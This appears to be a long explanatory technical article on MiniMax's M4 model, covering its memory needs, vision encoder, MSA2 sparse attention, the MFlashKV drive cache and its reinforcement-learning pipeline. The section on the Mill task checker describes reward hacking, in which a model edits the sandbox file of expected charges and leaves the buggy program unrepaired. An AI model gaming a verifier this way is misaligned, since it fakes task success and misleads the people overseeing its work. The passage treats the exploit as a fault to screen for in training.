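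Very few people will be able to run M4 on their own hardware, even with open weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* describes a test of that model on four H100 chips, which have a total of 320 gigabytes of memory. The Dell server listed on MiniMax's M3 page, the XE9680, holds eight H200 chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes. M3 fits comfortably on that server, but M4's weights take up 1.37 terabytes at 4 bits and would not fit even with nothing else in memory. A company would need at least two such servers and a fast connection between them. Holding the weights alone on gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each would take 43 cards.

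Universities and smaller companies would still benefit indirectly from open weights, because rival hosting services could offer M4 and researchers could rent machines to examine it. Training a model this size takes far more hardware than running it. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), a post on the system behind M4's reinforcement learning, describes work at the scale of 10,000 AI chips.

### Images and video in, text out

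The experts process lists of numbers, so a separate network, the vision encoder, first turns each picture into lists of the same kind. M4's vision encoder has 631 million parameters, according to TrustList, a software directory. That is about 0.02% of the model's 2.74 trillion parameters.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how such an encoder works in M3. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and runs the lists through a stack of attention layers so that each patch can draw on information from the others. It then merges neighbouring patches, and a small network converts the merged lists to the hidden size of the language model, which processes them alongside the text. M3's encoder has 32 layers and accepts images from 336 to 2,016 pixels a side, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

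If each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels and the encoder merges every four patches into one token, an image of 336 by 336 pixels would have 576 patches and become 144 tokens. An image of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels would become 5,184 tokens. A high-resolution screenshot can take up as much of the context window as several pages of text.

For video, the patches also extend over time, and the encoder records each patch's position in time as well as its vertical and horizontal position in the frame. If it took one small frame per second and joined the frames in pairs, a 30-minute video would become 900 × 144 tokens, or about 130,000. M4's context window could hold several times that many.

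MiniMax calls M4 "natively multimodal", as it did M3, whose training mixed text, images and video from the first step. The company believes early mixing lets the model connect words and images more deeply. It also found that interleaved data, such as web pages with pictures among the text, mattered more than people commonly assume. After rebuilding its data pipeline for such material, MiniMax could expand M3's training data to around 100 trillion tokens.

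NVIDIA's documentation lists M3's language module as a "MiniMax-M2.7 backbone", which seems to contradict this account of M3's training. The label more likely refers to a shared family of designs, since M3 cannot simply be M2.7 with an encoder attached. M2.7 has 62 layers with 256 experts each, while M3 has 60 layers and 128 experts.

Sources disagree about whether M4 accepts video. TrustList lists text, images and video as inputs, and describes the encoder as handling both images and video. Artificial Analysis lists only text and images. TrustList is very probably right, because M3 already accepted video and M4 would otherwise have lost that ability. NVIDIA (2026) describes M3 as suitable for videos of up to 30 minutes. The Artificial Analysis entry is probably just incomplete, since it doesn't report a failed attempt to use video, and none of the nine evaluations in its index appears to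 need video. TrustList's listing doesn't show how well M4 understands video.

The evidence for images is better. 爱范儿 had M4 edit photographs in Adobe's Lightroom Classic, which gives other software almost no access to its buttons and menus, so M4 had to find the controls by looking at the screen. After some difficulty, it found a function for applying a preset to many pictures at once, and it finished in 16 minutes.

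M4 outputs only text. MiniMax lists 3D modelling, games and video production among the model's strengths, but M4 produces these by writing code that a browser or another program runs. In 爱范儿's trial, it built a steam train scene with sound effects this way, without any outside images or recordings. MiniMax sells separate models, H3 Image and Speech 2.8, for generating pictures and speech directly.

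### Size and ability

It is reasonable to expect models with more parameters to perform better if they have similar designs and good enough training, but the parameter count is a poor guide to any particular model's ability. Press coverage often treats it as a measure of ability. For example, *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), an article from the state newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph on 中国宁波网, says that a model with more parameters learns richer knowledge and handles tasks better.

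MiniMax's own line provides a counterexample. M2.5 and M2.7 have the same number of parameters, the same experts and the same attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's index as 42 and 50. The specification did not change, so the eight points came from training and other changes that a parameter count leaves out. (M4's score of 47 comes from a later version of the index with different tests, and is not comparable with M2.7's 50.)

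Computing power used in training is a similarly loose guide. 有机大橘子 points to a recent post by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The reviewer compares this with the computation OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5, a much older model, and concludes that better methods have made up for a great deal of computation.

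爱范儿 partly credits M4's performance on office and research tasks to its 3 trillion parameters. That may be correct, but a trial of the finished model cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of M4's other changes. MiniMax would have to train a smaller model with the same design, data and methods, and compare the two.

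## Attention and memory for a million tokens: design and speed tests

M4's experts use the same amount of compute for every token, but attention needs more compute and the KV cache needs more memory as a text gets longer. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes limiting both by using a sliding window in most layers, which shrinks the cache to about a seventh of its size. Sliding-window attention did badly on long texts in MiniMax's tests for M2, and M4 instead uses sparse attention in all 68 layers.

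### How the costs grow

Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units known as heads. Every head has its own queries, so one head may match a pronoun to its noun while another finds the bracket that closes a line of code. M4 has 128 query heads in each layer. Several query heads can share one set of keys and values, and the size of the cache depends on how many sets there are:

cache in bytes = N × L × H × (d_k + d_v) × b

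Here N is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads, d_k and d_v the lengths of a key and a value, and b the bytes per number. The table applies the formula to a million tokens and 68 layers at one byte per number. M4 uses one list as both key and value, so that list is counted once.

| Layout | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
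| 128 key-value heads, with keys and values of 256 numbers | 65,536 | 4.46 TB |
| 4 key-value heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers | 1,024 | 69.6 GB |
| M4: one list of 256 numbers | 256 | 17.4 GB |

The middle row is the layout in MiniMax's paper on its earlier mechanism, MSA. This layout explains the company's statement that M4 needs a quarter of the previous cache per token. If M3 uses this layout in its 60 layers, its cache for a million tokens takes up 61.4 gigabytes. That is only 3.5 times the size of M4's cache, rather than four, because M4 has more layers.

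Computation also grows with context length. For every earlier token, each of M4's heads needs 256 multiplications to compare the query with the key and 192 to add in the value. Across 128 heads and 68 layers, that makes about 7.8 million operations per earlier token, counting additions. Computation with M4's parameters takes 132 billion operations per new token, so full attention would double the work at a context of about 17,000 tokens. At a million tokens it would take 7.8 trillion, 59 times as many as the parameters.

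### How MSA selects what to read

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism that MiniMax built for M3. The mechanism divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and adds a small index branch to each layer to select the blocks that the main attention will read. In the paper's test model, each of the four key-value heads serves 16 of the 64 query heads. For each new token, a layer works as follows.

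1. The index branch computes one short query for each group, and compares it with an index key for every earlier token:

 s(i,j) = q_idx(i) · k_idx(j) / √d_idx

2. Each block receives the highest score of any token in it.

3. Each group takes the 16 blocks with the highest scores. The block that contains the current token always gets a place.

4. The main branch runs ordinary attention on the tokens in those blocks, at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 of them.

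Because MSA ranks each block by its highest token score, a single good match can bring in the whole block. Suppose blocks had only four tokens, and the tokens in one block scored 0.1, 0.2, 4.1 and 0, while those in another all scored 1.5. The first block has the lower average, 1.1, but MSA picks it because of the 4.1. This suits a search for one name or number in a long document.

The choice of blocks is all or nothing, so the usual training signal can't show the index branch how to improve. MiniMax trains it to imitate the main branch instead. The main branch gives each token a share of its attention, P(j), and the index scores imply another set of shares, Q(j). Training reduces the difference between them, which the KL divergence measures:

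KL = Σ P(j) · log(P(j) / Q(j))

If the main branch gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10% of its attention and the index implies 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.20. It falls to zero when the shares match. This signal adjusts only the index branch.

At the start of training, both branches process the whole text so that the index can learn from complete attention patterns. In the test model, this warm-up took 40 billion of the 3 trillion training tokens. After that, the comparison covers only the tokens in the selected blocks. If the index wrongly skips a block, the main branch doesn't process it either, so the comparison provides no information about the mistake, which makes a good warm-up very important.

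MSA reduces the work of the main branch to a fixed amount, but the index branch still scans every earlier token. Lai and colleagues give these totals for one layer and a text of N tokens:

full attention: 2 · H_q · d · N²

MSA: H_kv · d_idx · N² + 4 · H_q · d · N · 2,048

H_q and H_kv are the numbers of query and key-value heads, and d is the length of a query. With N = 1,048,576, 64 query heads, four key-value heads and vectors of length 128 throughout, full attention takes 17.2 billion operations per token. MSA takes 604 million, which is the 28.4-fold reduction the paper reports. Almost 90% of those operations, 537 million, are in the index branch, so any successor had to deal with the index as well as the cache.

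### The changes in MSA2

M3 used MSA in 57 of its 60 layers, according to the 2026 survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. All of M4's layers use MSA2, which keeps MSA's two branches. PyTorchKR and an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, describe the same changes to those branches.

All 128 query heads in a layer now share one key-value head and its single list of 256 numbers. This produces the fourfold saving in cache, but it complicates how the model records positions. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with a token's position. Suppose each position adds 10 degrees. Two identical pairs of length 1 at positions 3 and 5 are then 20 degrees apart, and their dot product is cos 20°, or 0.94. The result is the same at positions 103 and 105, so the comparison depends on the distance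 between the tokens.

If RoPE rotated the values, attention would add together lists rotated by different angles. A system can rotate the result back afterwards, but doing so in a compact number format introduces rounding errors. MiniMax therefore rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers and uses the other 192 as the value.

MSA2 also shrinks the blocks from 128 tokens to 16 and selects 128 of them instead of 16, so the budget remains 2,048 tokens. In a context of a million tokens, M4 reads 128 of the 62,500 blocks, or about 0.2%. MSA would read the same share, but from at most 16 places. If an agent needs to see 40 calls to a function scattered through a large program, 16 blocks can't cover them all unless some calls are close together. M4 has enough blocks to cover all 40, and it reads less irrelevant code around each one.

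Large blocks helped MSA because a chip works best when it does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads. MSA's prefill software reads a block once and processes together all the queries that selected it. Lai and colleagues estimate that this gives about 85 operations per byte, two-thirds of the block size, compared with 16 for going through the text query by query. Blocks of 16 tokens would reduce the 85 to about 11. M4 doesn't need this method, because 128 heads use every list that the chip reads. By the same paper's formula, going query by query then gives about 128 operations per byte. The shared list probably made the smaller blocks practical.

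The index branch now has 16 query heads and one key head of 128 numbers. It combines every four consecutive index keys into one, using learned weights, so a million tokens have only 250,000 index keys. The main branch still reads the uncombined lists. MiniMax counts this as a fourfold saving in index computation and storage, but the saving in computation is relative to 16 heads without compression. The index needs the same amount of computation as the four index heads in the MSA paper's test model, because four times as many heads scan a quarter as many keys.

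At a million tokens, the index takes about 70 billion operations per token across M4's 68 layers, and the main branch takes 16 billion. The total, about 86 billion, is roughly a ninetieth of what full attention would need and less than the 132 billion operations for the parameters.

The last change is that M4 selects the blocks for each layer two layers in advance, so layer 30's selection is ready at layer 28. The index can then run alongside other work instead of delaying it. The drawback is that the selection uses the token's list of numbers before two more layers have revised it. MiniMax accepts this because the head start gives the system time to fetch data from a drive.

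### MFlashKV: keeping the cache on drives

M4 may read a block for one token, skip it for the next thousand and then read it again, so the system can't delete blocks that seem unimportant. MFlashKV keeps the full cache on solid-state drives, either in the same server or elsewhere on the network. For each active session, HBM holds the compressed index, the first blocks of the text, the most recent blocks, and older blocks that the model reads often. The first blocks stay in HBM because nearly every query selects them.

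At 8 bits per number, a block of 16 tokens takes up 16 × 256 = 4,096 bytes in each layer. Drives read data in pages of the same size, so fetching a block wastes nothing. The blocks for layer 30 reach the chip in this way:

1. At layer 28, the index branch selects 128 blocks.
2. MFlashKV checks which of them are missing from HBM.
3. The AI chip itself requests the missing blocks from the drives.
4. The model continues with its other computation while the drives respond.
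5. Attention in layer 30 starts once every block has arrived.

TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026) reports a median of 14.2 milliseconds per output token. If each pass through the 68 layers produces one token, a layer takes about 0.21 milliseconds, and the two-layer head start gives the drives about 0.4 milliseconds. A fast drive typically handles a small request in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the drives can avoid adding delay if there is no queue.

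Queues would be a serious problem if the drives had to supply every block. Each token needs 128 blocks, which total 35.7 megabytes across all layers, so one session at that speed would read 2.5 gigabytes per second. For 768 sessions, that would be 1.9 terabytes per second, which would take well over a hundred fast drives. If 95% of the blocks were already in HBM, about ten drives might be enough. MFlashKV therefore depends on the model returning to the same blocks often, and tasks that jump around a text unpredictably would put more load on the drives.

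MiniMax tested the system by replaying 768 sessions at once. With the cache on drives, it reached 99.3% of the throughput of a setup that kept everything in HBM, with the same median time per token. 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026) also reports 39% higher throughput than HBM alone, and attributes it to the larger capacity. The two results could both be right if the test conditions differed, because drives can at best match HBM when it has room for every session, but let the chip serve more sessions at once when HBM is full. The high throughput suggests that slow reads added little time overall, though the median doesn't rule out occasional pauses for individual users.

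MiniMax estimates that storage costs $1.25 per gigabyte on drives and $220 in HBM. At those prices, moving the cache for a million tokens from HBM to drives cuts its cost by 99.4%, from about $3,830 to $22. The saving for a whole session is smaller because the index stays in HBM. At one byte per number, the index for a million tokens takes up about 2.2 gigabytes, or $479 worth of HBM. Including the index, the cost falls by 88%, from about $4,310 to $500, before counting the frequently read blocks that also stay in HBM.

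The effect on capacity is still large. A chip with 70 gigabytes of spare HBM could hold either four full caches or 32 of these indexes. In practice it would hold fewer than 32, because each session also needs some blocks in HBM.

MiniMax has published MFlashKV under the permissive MIT licence, so outsiders can now test it. It supports Nvidia and Huawei chips. According to *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* (杨, 2026), the published part is the engine that reads from and writes to the drives.

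### Other systems for large caches

Earlier systems had already stored KV caches outside HBM. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several that used ordinary memory, remote memory or networked storage, and describes one that Alibaba Cloud sells as a service. The service shortens the wait for the first output token by up to 80%, because it can reuse the stored cache of an earlier request before decode starts. MFlashKV reads from drives during decode, potentially in every layer for every token, which is much harder to do without slowing the model. Sparse attention makes this possible, because full attention would have to read the entire cache each time.

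DeepSeek focused on shrinking the cache itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares keys, values and index results between layers and stores its main cache at 4 bits per number. M4 keeps a separate list for each layer, and MiniMax matched blocks to drive pages assuming 8 bits per number. Storing M4's cache at 4 bits would halve it to 8.7 gigabytes, and sharing each list between two layers would halve it again. Both steps risk losing detail. MiniMax has less reason to take that risk than a developer who must fit everything in HBM, because most of M4's cache is on cheap drives.

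DeepSeek's model also has a hierarchical index, which narrows the search in stages. That could help M4 more than a smaller cache would, because M4's index accounts for most of its attention work at full length and has to stay in HBM.

### What the speed tests measured

MiniMax says in its announcement that MSA2 has 4.48 times the prefill throughput and 8 times the decode throughput of the previous version. According to PyTorchKR, these figures come from tests of the attention kernel, the software that performs the main branch's calculation on the chip. The tests left out the index branch and block selection, so the figures don't measure the speed of the whole model.

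The table gives the results relative to MSA. MiniMax also tested the attention of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an earlier and larger DeepSeek model. The backward pass is the part of training that calculates how to adjust the parameters.

| Kernel test | MSA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MSA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass (16-bit) | 1 | 3.57 | 3.98 |
| Training, backward pass (16-bit) | 1 | 0.96 | 1.54 |
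| Prefill (8-bit) | 1 | 3.26 | 4.48 |
| Decode (8-bit) | 1 | 6.30 | 8.00 |

These ratios compare operations per second, and MSA2 has more operations to perform. Each mechanism kept its own arrangement of heads. If MSA ran with the 64 heads in its paper, it needed 16,384 multiplications for each selected token, while MSA2 needs 57,344, or 3.5 times as many. On that assumption, MSA2's decode attention, at 8 times the rate, would finish in about 44% of the time MSA took, and its prefill attention in about 78%. Its backward pass would take more than twice as long.

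Leaving out the selection of blocks also favours MSA2. Because its blocks are smaller, the system has to pick eight times as many of them from eight times as many candidates. Lai and colleagues found that, on a text of 512,000 tokens, MSA's selection software took 2.7 times as long to pick 32 of 8,192 blocks as to pick 16 of 4,096. M4's two-layer head start can hide some of this work, but the chip still has to do it.

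The earlier tests of MSA were broader. On Nvidia's H800, MSA ran 14.2 times faster than full attention in prefill and 7.6 times faster in decode at a million tokens, including the time spent selecting blocks. Block selection is one reason both speedups are smaller than the 28.4-fold reduction in operations. For complete models, MiniMax reports that M3 is 9 times faster than M2 in prefill and 15 times faster in decode at the same length. Multiplying these figures by the MSA2 ratios would not give M4's speed, because they measure different things and M4 is a much larger model.

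The MFlashKV replay covers a running system, but it compares two places to store M4's cache and does not show how much faster MSA2 makes the model.

### What sparse selection can miss

If the index branch misses a useful block, the model can still find it, because other layers make their own selections and the next token starts a new search. Earlier tokens may also already carry some of the block's information. But even if all 68 layers selected entirely different blocks, one token could directly access only 139,000 of a million earlier tokens.

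Sparse attention should work well for finding a clause in a contract, because the task needs only a few blocks. Finding the one invoice among 10,000 that has no matching payment is harder, because no single passage contains the answer. The model would have to work through the records in steps and write down intermediate results.

The best published evidence on accuracy concerns MSA. Lai and colleagues took a 109-billion-parameter model trained with full attention, converted it to MSA and trained it further on long texts. They then compared it with a full-attention version at 128,000 tokens on RULER and HELMET, two collections of long-text tasks.

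| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, overall | 72.00 | 72.12 |
| Finding several planted items | 96.63 | 98.87 |
| Finding the commonest words | 46.35 | 45.00 |
| Answering questions | 47.80 | 46.80 |
| Tracing linked variables | 97.80 | 96.80 |
| HELMET, overall | 46.53 | 45.93 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 70.40 | 72.80 |
| Ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.60 | 32.50 |

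MSA did better at finding planted items and slightly worse at several tasks that combine information from many places, which roughly fits how it works. The losses are small, especially compared with the 18 points that M2's sliding-window hybrid lost on common words at the same length. A second model, trained with MSA from the start, scored 77.5 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, against 75.0 for full attention.

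These results are encouraging for M4, but the index has to be far more selective at M4's full length of a million tokens, where 2,048 tokens are 0.2% of the text, compared with 1.6% at 128,000. The paper mentions a "residual long-context retrieval gap" and suggests that longer sparse training, a larger selection budget or a richer index could close it. MSA2 has a richer index but keeps the budget at 2,048.

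Some of MSA2's other changes could make misses more likely. M4's 128 heads all read the same blocks, whereas in MSA each group of heads selected its own. Combining four index keys can also weaken a match. If one key would score 4 and the other three 0, an equally weighted combination scores only 1. Training can adjust the weights, and 16 index heads give M4 more ways to recognise a useful passage, so the net effect has to be measured.

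Another team tried to convert OLMo-3, an openly published language model, using MSA's method, then switched to a method called LogGate (*Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention*, 2026). MiniMax had expected its recipe to transfer to other models with little modification. The team's switch is weak evidence against that, and it concerns converting an existing model rather than training one from the start.

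MiniMax's M4 announcement gives memory and throughput figures for MSA2, but none for retrieval accuracy. After a 90-minute programming task, 爱范儿 had the impression that M4 keeps to its original goal over hundreds or even thousands of steps. This is useful evidence about long jobs, but an agent can keep to its goal by rereading its files and notes, without retrieving anything from far back in its context.

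The million-token window is only a limit on how much text M4 accepts. To find out how well M4 uses that text, a tester could ask the same questions with the relevant facts spread through 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, and see how far the scores fall.

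## Training experiments: reinforcement learning at 2.74 trillion parameters

M4's more efficient attention also helps in training, because an agent's attempt at a long task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. MiniMax trained M4 in four stages. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning produced one general model. Reinforcement learning then turned copies of that model into specialists on 28 task tracks, and distillation combined their abilities in a single model. Most of the public detail comes from 雷峰网's account of the technical report.

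### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Yan Junjie said on 6 December that M4's pre-training had finished two months earlier. MiniMax spent the next two months building up its RL system instead of releasing the model, according to ITBear's *MiniMax复盘M4进展 强化学习算力占比拟提至50%* (2026), an unsigned report from a Chinese technology site.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, such as a full record of an agent repairing a program. RL needs this stage because it can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain only failures, so RL has no successful attempt to reinforce. If SFT raises the success rate to one in ten, about 81% of such groups will contain at least one success.

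### Twenty-eight specialists

Each specialist starts from the same SFT model and trains on one track, with its own tasks, environments and reward rules. MiniMax calls this "scale-out" and the later merging of the specialists "scale-in". MiniMax's announcement describes the tracks as 28 distinct domains, but 雷峰网 counts 28 tracks in at least seven domains, including coding, computer use and office work.

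Training each track in a separate run means that MiniMax doesn't have to balance very different rewards in a single run. A coding task, for example, may reward a program for passing its tests, while an office task may reward a correct spreadsheet. MiniMax can also train the tracks at the same time on separate clusters of chips, and add a track without repeating the others.

However, a specialist learns nothing from the other tracks during RL, and MiniMax has to merge the specialists afterwards. The natural comparison would be a single RL run on all the tasks with the same total compute. 雷峰网 describes no such experiment, so the choice of 28 specialists rests on reasoning rather than a measured gain.

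### How MiniMax makes and checks tasks

RL at this scale uses up tasks quickly, so MiniMax built a system called MSynth to supply them. MSynth divides every task into a query, a world and a verifier. For example, if a shop's software charges some customers twice, the query is an instruction to find and fix the fault. The world is a sandbox containing the software, a copy of the order records and the tools the model may use. The verifier runs a set of orders through the repaired program and checks the charges.

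A second system, Mill, tests each new task before training uses it. An author builds the task, a solver attempts it independently, and a reviewer examines the result. The process looks for these faults:

- The verifier is too loose. If it checks only that nobody pays twice, a program that charges nobody will pass.
- The verifier rejects valid solutions, for example because it expects a function name that the query never mentioned.
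- The model can exploit the test. If the file with the expected charges is in the sandbox, the model can edit the file instead of repairing the program.

A loophole can do a lot of damage even when few attempts use it. If 4% of attempts repair the program honestly and 1% edit the file, a fifth of the rewarded attempts teach the model to cheat. That share is likely to grow as training continues, because editing a file is easier than finding a bug.

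Mill can miss rare exploits. If a solver would find a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, ten trial attempts have only a 1% chance of revealing it, while 10,000 attempts during RL would probably find it about ten times. If the same model plays all three roles, it may also miss the same flaws in each. 雷峰网 does not report how many tasks Mill rejects or how many faulty ones get through, so how well it filters is unknown.

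MSynth builds tasks from real situations, failures in records of the model at work, and snapshots of users' workspaces, restored with the users' permission. It also writes tasks for abilities in which the model is weak, which keeps the tasks useful as the model improves. But if MiniMax uses a benchmark to find a weakness and then trains on similar tasks, the score on that benchmark may rise more than the underlying ability.

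### The CISPO objective

Once the verifier has scored a group of attempts, the RL algorithm has to decide how strongly to adjust the model for each token. M4 uses CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which MiniMax introduced with M1. The training program changes the parameters so as to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1 / Σ |o(i)|) · Σ Σ sg(c(i,t)) · A(i,t) · log π(o(i,t)) ]

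where c(i,t) = min(r(i,t), 1 + ε) and r(i,t) = π(o(i,t)) / π_old(o(i,t))

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for an average over tasks.
- o(i) is attempt number i in a group of attempts at the same task, and o(i,t) is its token number t. The double sum runs over every token of every attempt in the group.
- |o(i)| is the number of tokens in the attempt that take part in training.
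- π is the probability that the current model gives to a token, considering the task and everything before the token. π_old is the same probability in the copy of the model that produced the attempt.
- r is the ratio of the two probabilities, 1 + ε is the cap, and c is the ratio after capping.
- sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training program to treat c as a fixed number when it works out how to change the parameters.
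- A is the advantage, which measures how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group. In M1's version it is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

(M1's version also has a lower limit on the ratio, but MiniMax set it so low that it had no effect.)

The two probabilities differ because the model keeps changing while attempts are under way. An agent may need hours to finish a task, and by then training may have updated the parameters many times. The ratio corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that are more probable under the current model than under the old copy. But a very large ratio would let a single token dominate the update.

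Suppose a model writes "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, corrects a mistake and solves the problem. The old copy of the model gave the token "Wait" a probability of 2%, and the current model gives it 10%, so the ratio is 5. If the advantage is 1 and the cap is 2, CISPO reduces the ratio to 2 and still makes the token more likely.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that OpenAI introduced in 2017, treats the token differently. For each token it maximises:

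min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps r between two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the expression becomes the smaller of 5 and 1.2, which is 1.2. A slight change in the parameters doesn't change this value, so the token has no effect on the update.

| Multiplier on the token's update, for a ratio of 5 | Successful attempt (A = 1) | Failed attempt (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
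| No limit | 5 | −5 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | −5 |
| CISPO, cap of 2 | 2 | −2 |

When an attempt fails, PPO doesn't limit the token's influence, because it uses the smaller of −5 and −1.2, which is −5. CISPO applies the same cap whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

MiniMax argues for CISPO on the grounds that rare tokens can matter most. Words such as "however" and "wait" mark the points where a model reconsiders. Their ratios rise quickly because they start from low probabilities, and PPO then drops them from later updates on the same attempts. The counterargument is that PPO's limit stops training from raising a token's probability too far based on old attempts. In the example, the token is already five times as likely as before. CISPO could still raise its probability further, because it limits the size of each update but not the total change.

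CISPO also divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group. If training averaged each attempt separately, a token in a 1,000-token attempt would count nine times as much as one in a 9,000-token attempt. With CISPO, both count equally, which matters for agents because their attempts vary so much in length.

In the M1 report, MiniMax tested CISPO on its own by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO, a close relative of PPO, in half as many training steps. The reduction may be different for M4, which has more than 80 times as many parameters and is trained on tasks that involve tools and long interactions. 雷峰网 describes the algorithm for M4 but doesn't compare it with another one.

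### Why small updates vanish in 4-bit precision

RL needs many copies of the model to produce attempts. One copy of M4 takes up 5.48 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 1.37 terabytes at 4 bits. MiniMax therefore uses 4-bit numbers (FP4) in RL. It keeps a more precise master copy of the parameters for training, and regularly sends a version rounded to 4 bits to the chips that produce attempts.

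A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, multiplied by a shared scaling factor. If a parameter is exactly 1 and a training step raises it by 0.001, the master copy becomes 1.001 but the 4-bit copy stays at 1. The 4-bit copy changes only after 250 such steps, when the master copy reaches 1.25 and is rounded to 1.5. Until then, the model that attempts the tasks behaves as if the parameter had not changed.

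One of MiniMax's two remedies is stochastic rounding, which rounds a value up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 1.001 is 0.2% of the way from 1 to 1.5, so it rounds up to 1.5 with a probability of 0.2% and otherwise rounds down to 1. Among a million such parameters, about 2,000 increase by 0.5, so the average change is 0.001, which matches the intended update, although individual parameters become noisier.

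The other remedy is to start the master copy from the precise SFT parameters instead of their rounded versions. Rounded parameters all start on a permitted value, as far as possible from the midpoints where rounding switches to another value, while some precise parameters are always close to a midpoint. A parameter at 1.2495 needs only one step of 0.001 to round to 1.5 instead of 1. If the parameters are evenly spread between 1 and 1.5, each such step changes the rounded value of about 0.2% of them, the same share as with stochastic rounding.

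雷峰网 reports these methods but gives no scores from a run without them, so their effect on M4's final ability is unknown. The rounding problem does follow from arithmetic. A useful test would be to train the same model at 4 and 16 bits and compare the scores.

### Two optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the parameters. M4 uses Muon for the large grids of parameters that make up most of the network, and AdamW for the rest, including the tables that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back.

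AdamW treats each parameter separately. For each one it keeps m, a running average of the gradient (the direction and strength of the desired change), and v, a running average of the gradient's square:

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η sets the general step size, and ε is a small stabilising number unrelated to the one in CISPO. Dividing by √v makes steps similar in size for parameters with weak and strong gradients. Over a long run this can be harmful, because parameters with negligible gradients slowly drift. If a parameter's gradient is a steady 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻¹², AdamW still takes almost a full step each time. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the step shrinks to about 1% of full size. MiniMax adjusted ε to reduce this drift.

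Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradient and evens out its strength in different directions. If the average has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon updates the matrix about equally in both. Muon stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves up to 11 terabytes of memory for a model of M4's size at four bytes per number.

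### Penalising tokens and turns together

Rewarding a model only for correct results does not train it to be quick. *Forge*, MiniMax's post on the first version of its RL system, had warned of agents that reach the right answer but take too long in practice. Subtracting a penalty for every reasoning token may not solve this, because an agent can reduce the penalty without reducing the total resources it uses.

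For example, an agent that thinks carefully might finish a repair in 20 turns of 1,000 tokens, or 20,000 in all. If training penalized long reasoning in each turn, the agent might use only 500 tokens per turn, make more mistakes and need 50 turns. It would then produce 25,000 tokens and wait for 30 more tool calls.

M4's training penalises reasoning tokens and the number of turns. It measures an attempt's length relative to other attempts at the same task, because a fixed scale stops working on long tasks. If the penalty reached its maximum at 100,000 tokens, attempts of 150,000 and 300,000 tokens would receive the same penalty, and training would not favour the shorter one.

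On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the joint penalty reduced total output by about 20%. There were clearly fewer turns, each turn contained more, and scores improved at several levels of reasoning effort. This is one of the more informative experiments in 雷峰网's account because it examines one change and reports both output length and quality. However, it is unclear whether the 20% saving is relative to a penalty on reasoning tokens alone, which would show that counting turns helps, or to no penalty, which would show only that penalties shorten attempts.

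### Merging the specialists

After RL, MiniMax combined its specialist models for 28 tracks into one model using multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which the specialists are the teachers and the combined model is the student. The teachers are MiniMax's own models, so this distillation is separate from the allegations about Claude.

1. The student attempts a task by itself.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
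3. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist rates it higher than the student did, and less likely if it rates it lower.

In the usual form of this method, the signal for token t is:

A(t) = log π_teacher(o(t)) − log π_student(o(t))

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61. If the student gave it 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10.

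With MOPD, the specialist provides a training signal for every token of the student's own attempts, including its mistakes, whereas a verifier gives one result for an entire attempt. Copying the specialists' finished attempts would be simpler, but the student would then train only on situations that a specialist gets into, and its own mistakes could lead to situations it had not been trained on.

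The method also saves computation, because the specialist can process the attempt's tokens in parallel and doesn't have to run the tools again. It returns only one number per token. If it returned a probability for every token in a vocabulary as large as M3's at each position, using two bytes per probability, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would produce 40 gigabytes of data.

Long attempts still take a lot of compute, so MiniMax first trained the student on short opening stretches, then lengthened them once the results had stabilized. If a full attempt has 200,000 tokens, a 25,000-token stretch requires generating an eighth as many. The later part of an attempt may also be of little use early in training, because a bad decision near the start can make everything after it irrelevant. However, training on short stretches risks giving the student less practice at the end of a task, when an agent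 has to check its work and decide whether to stop.

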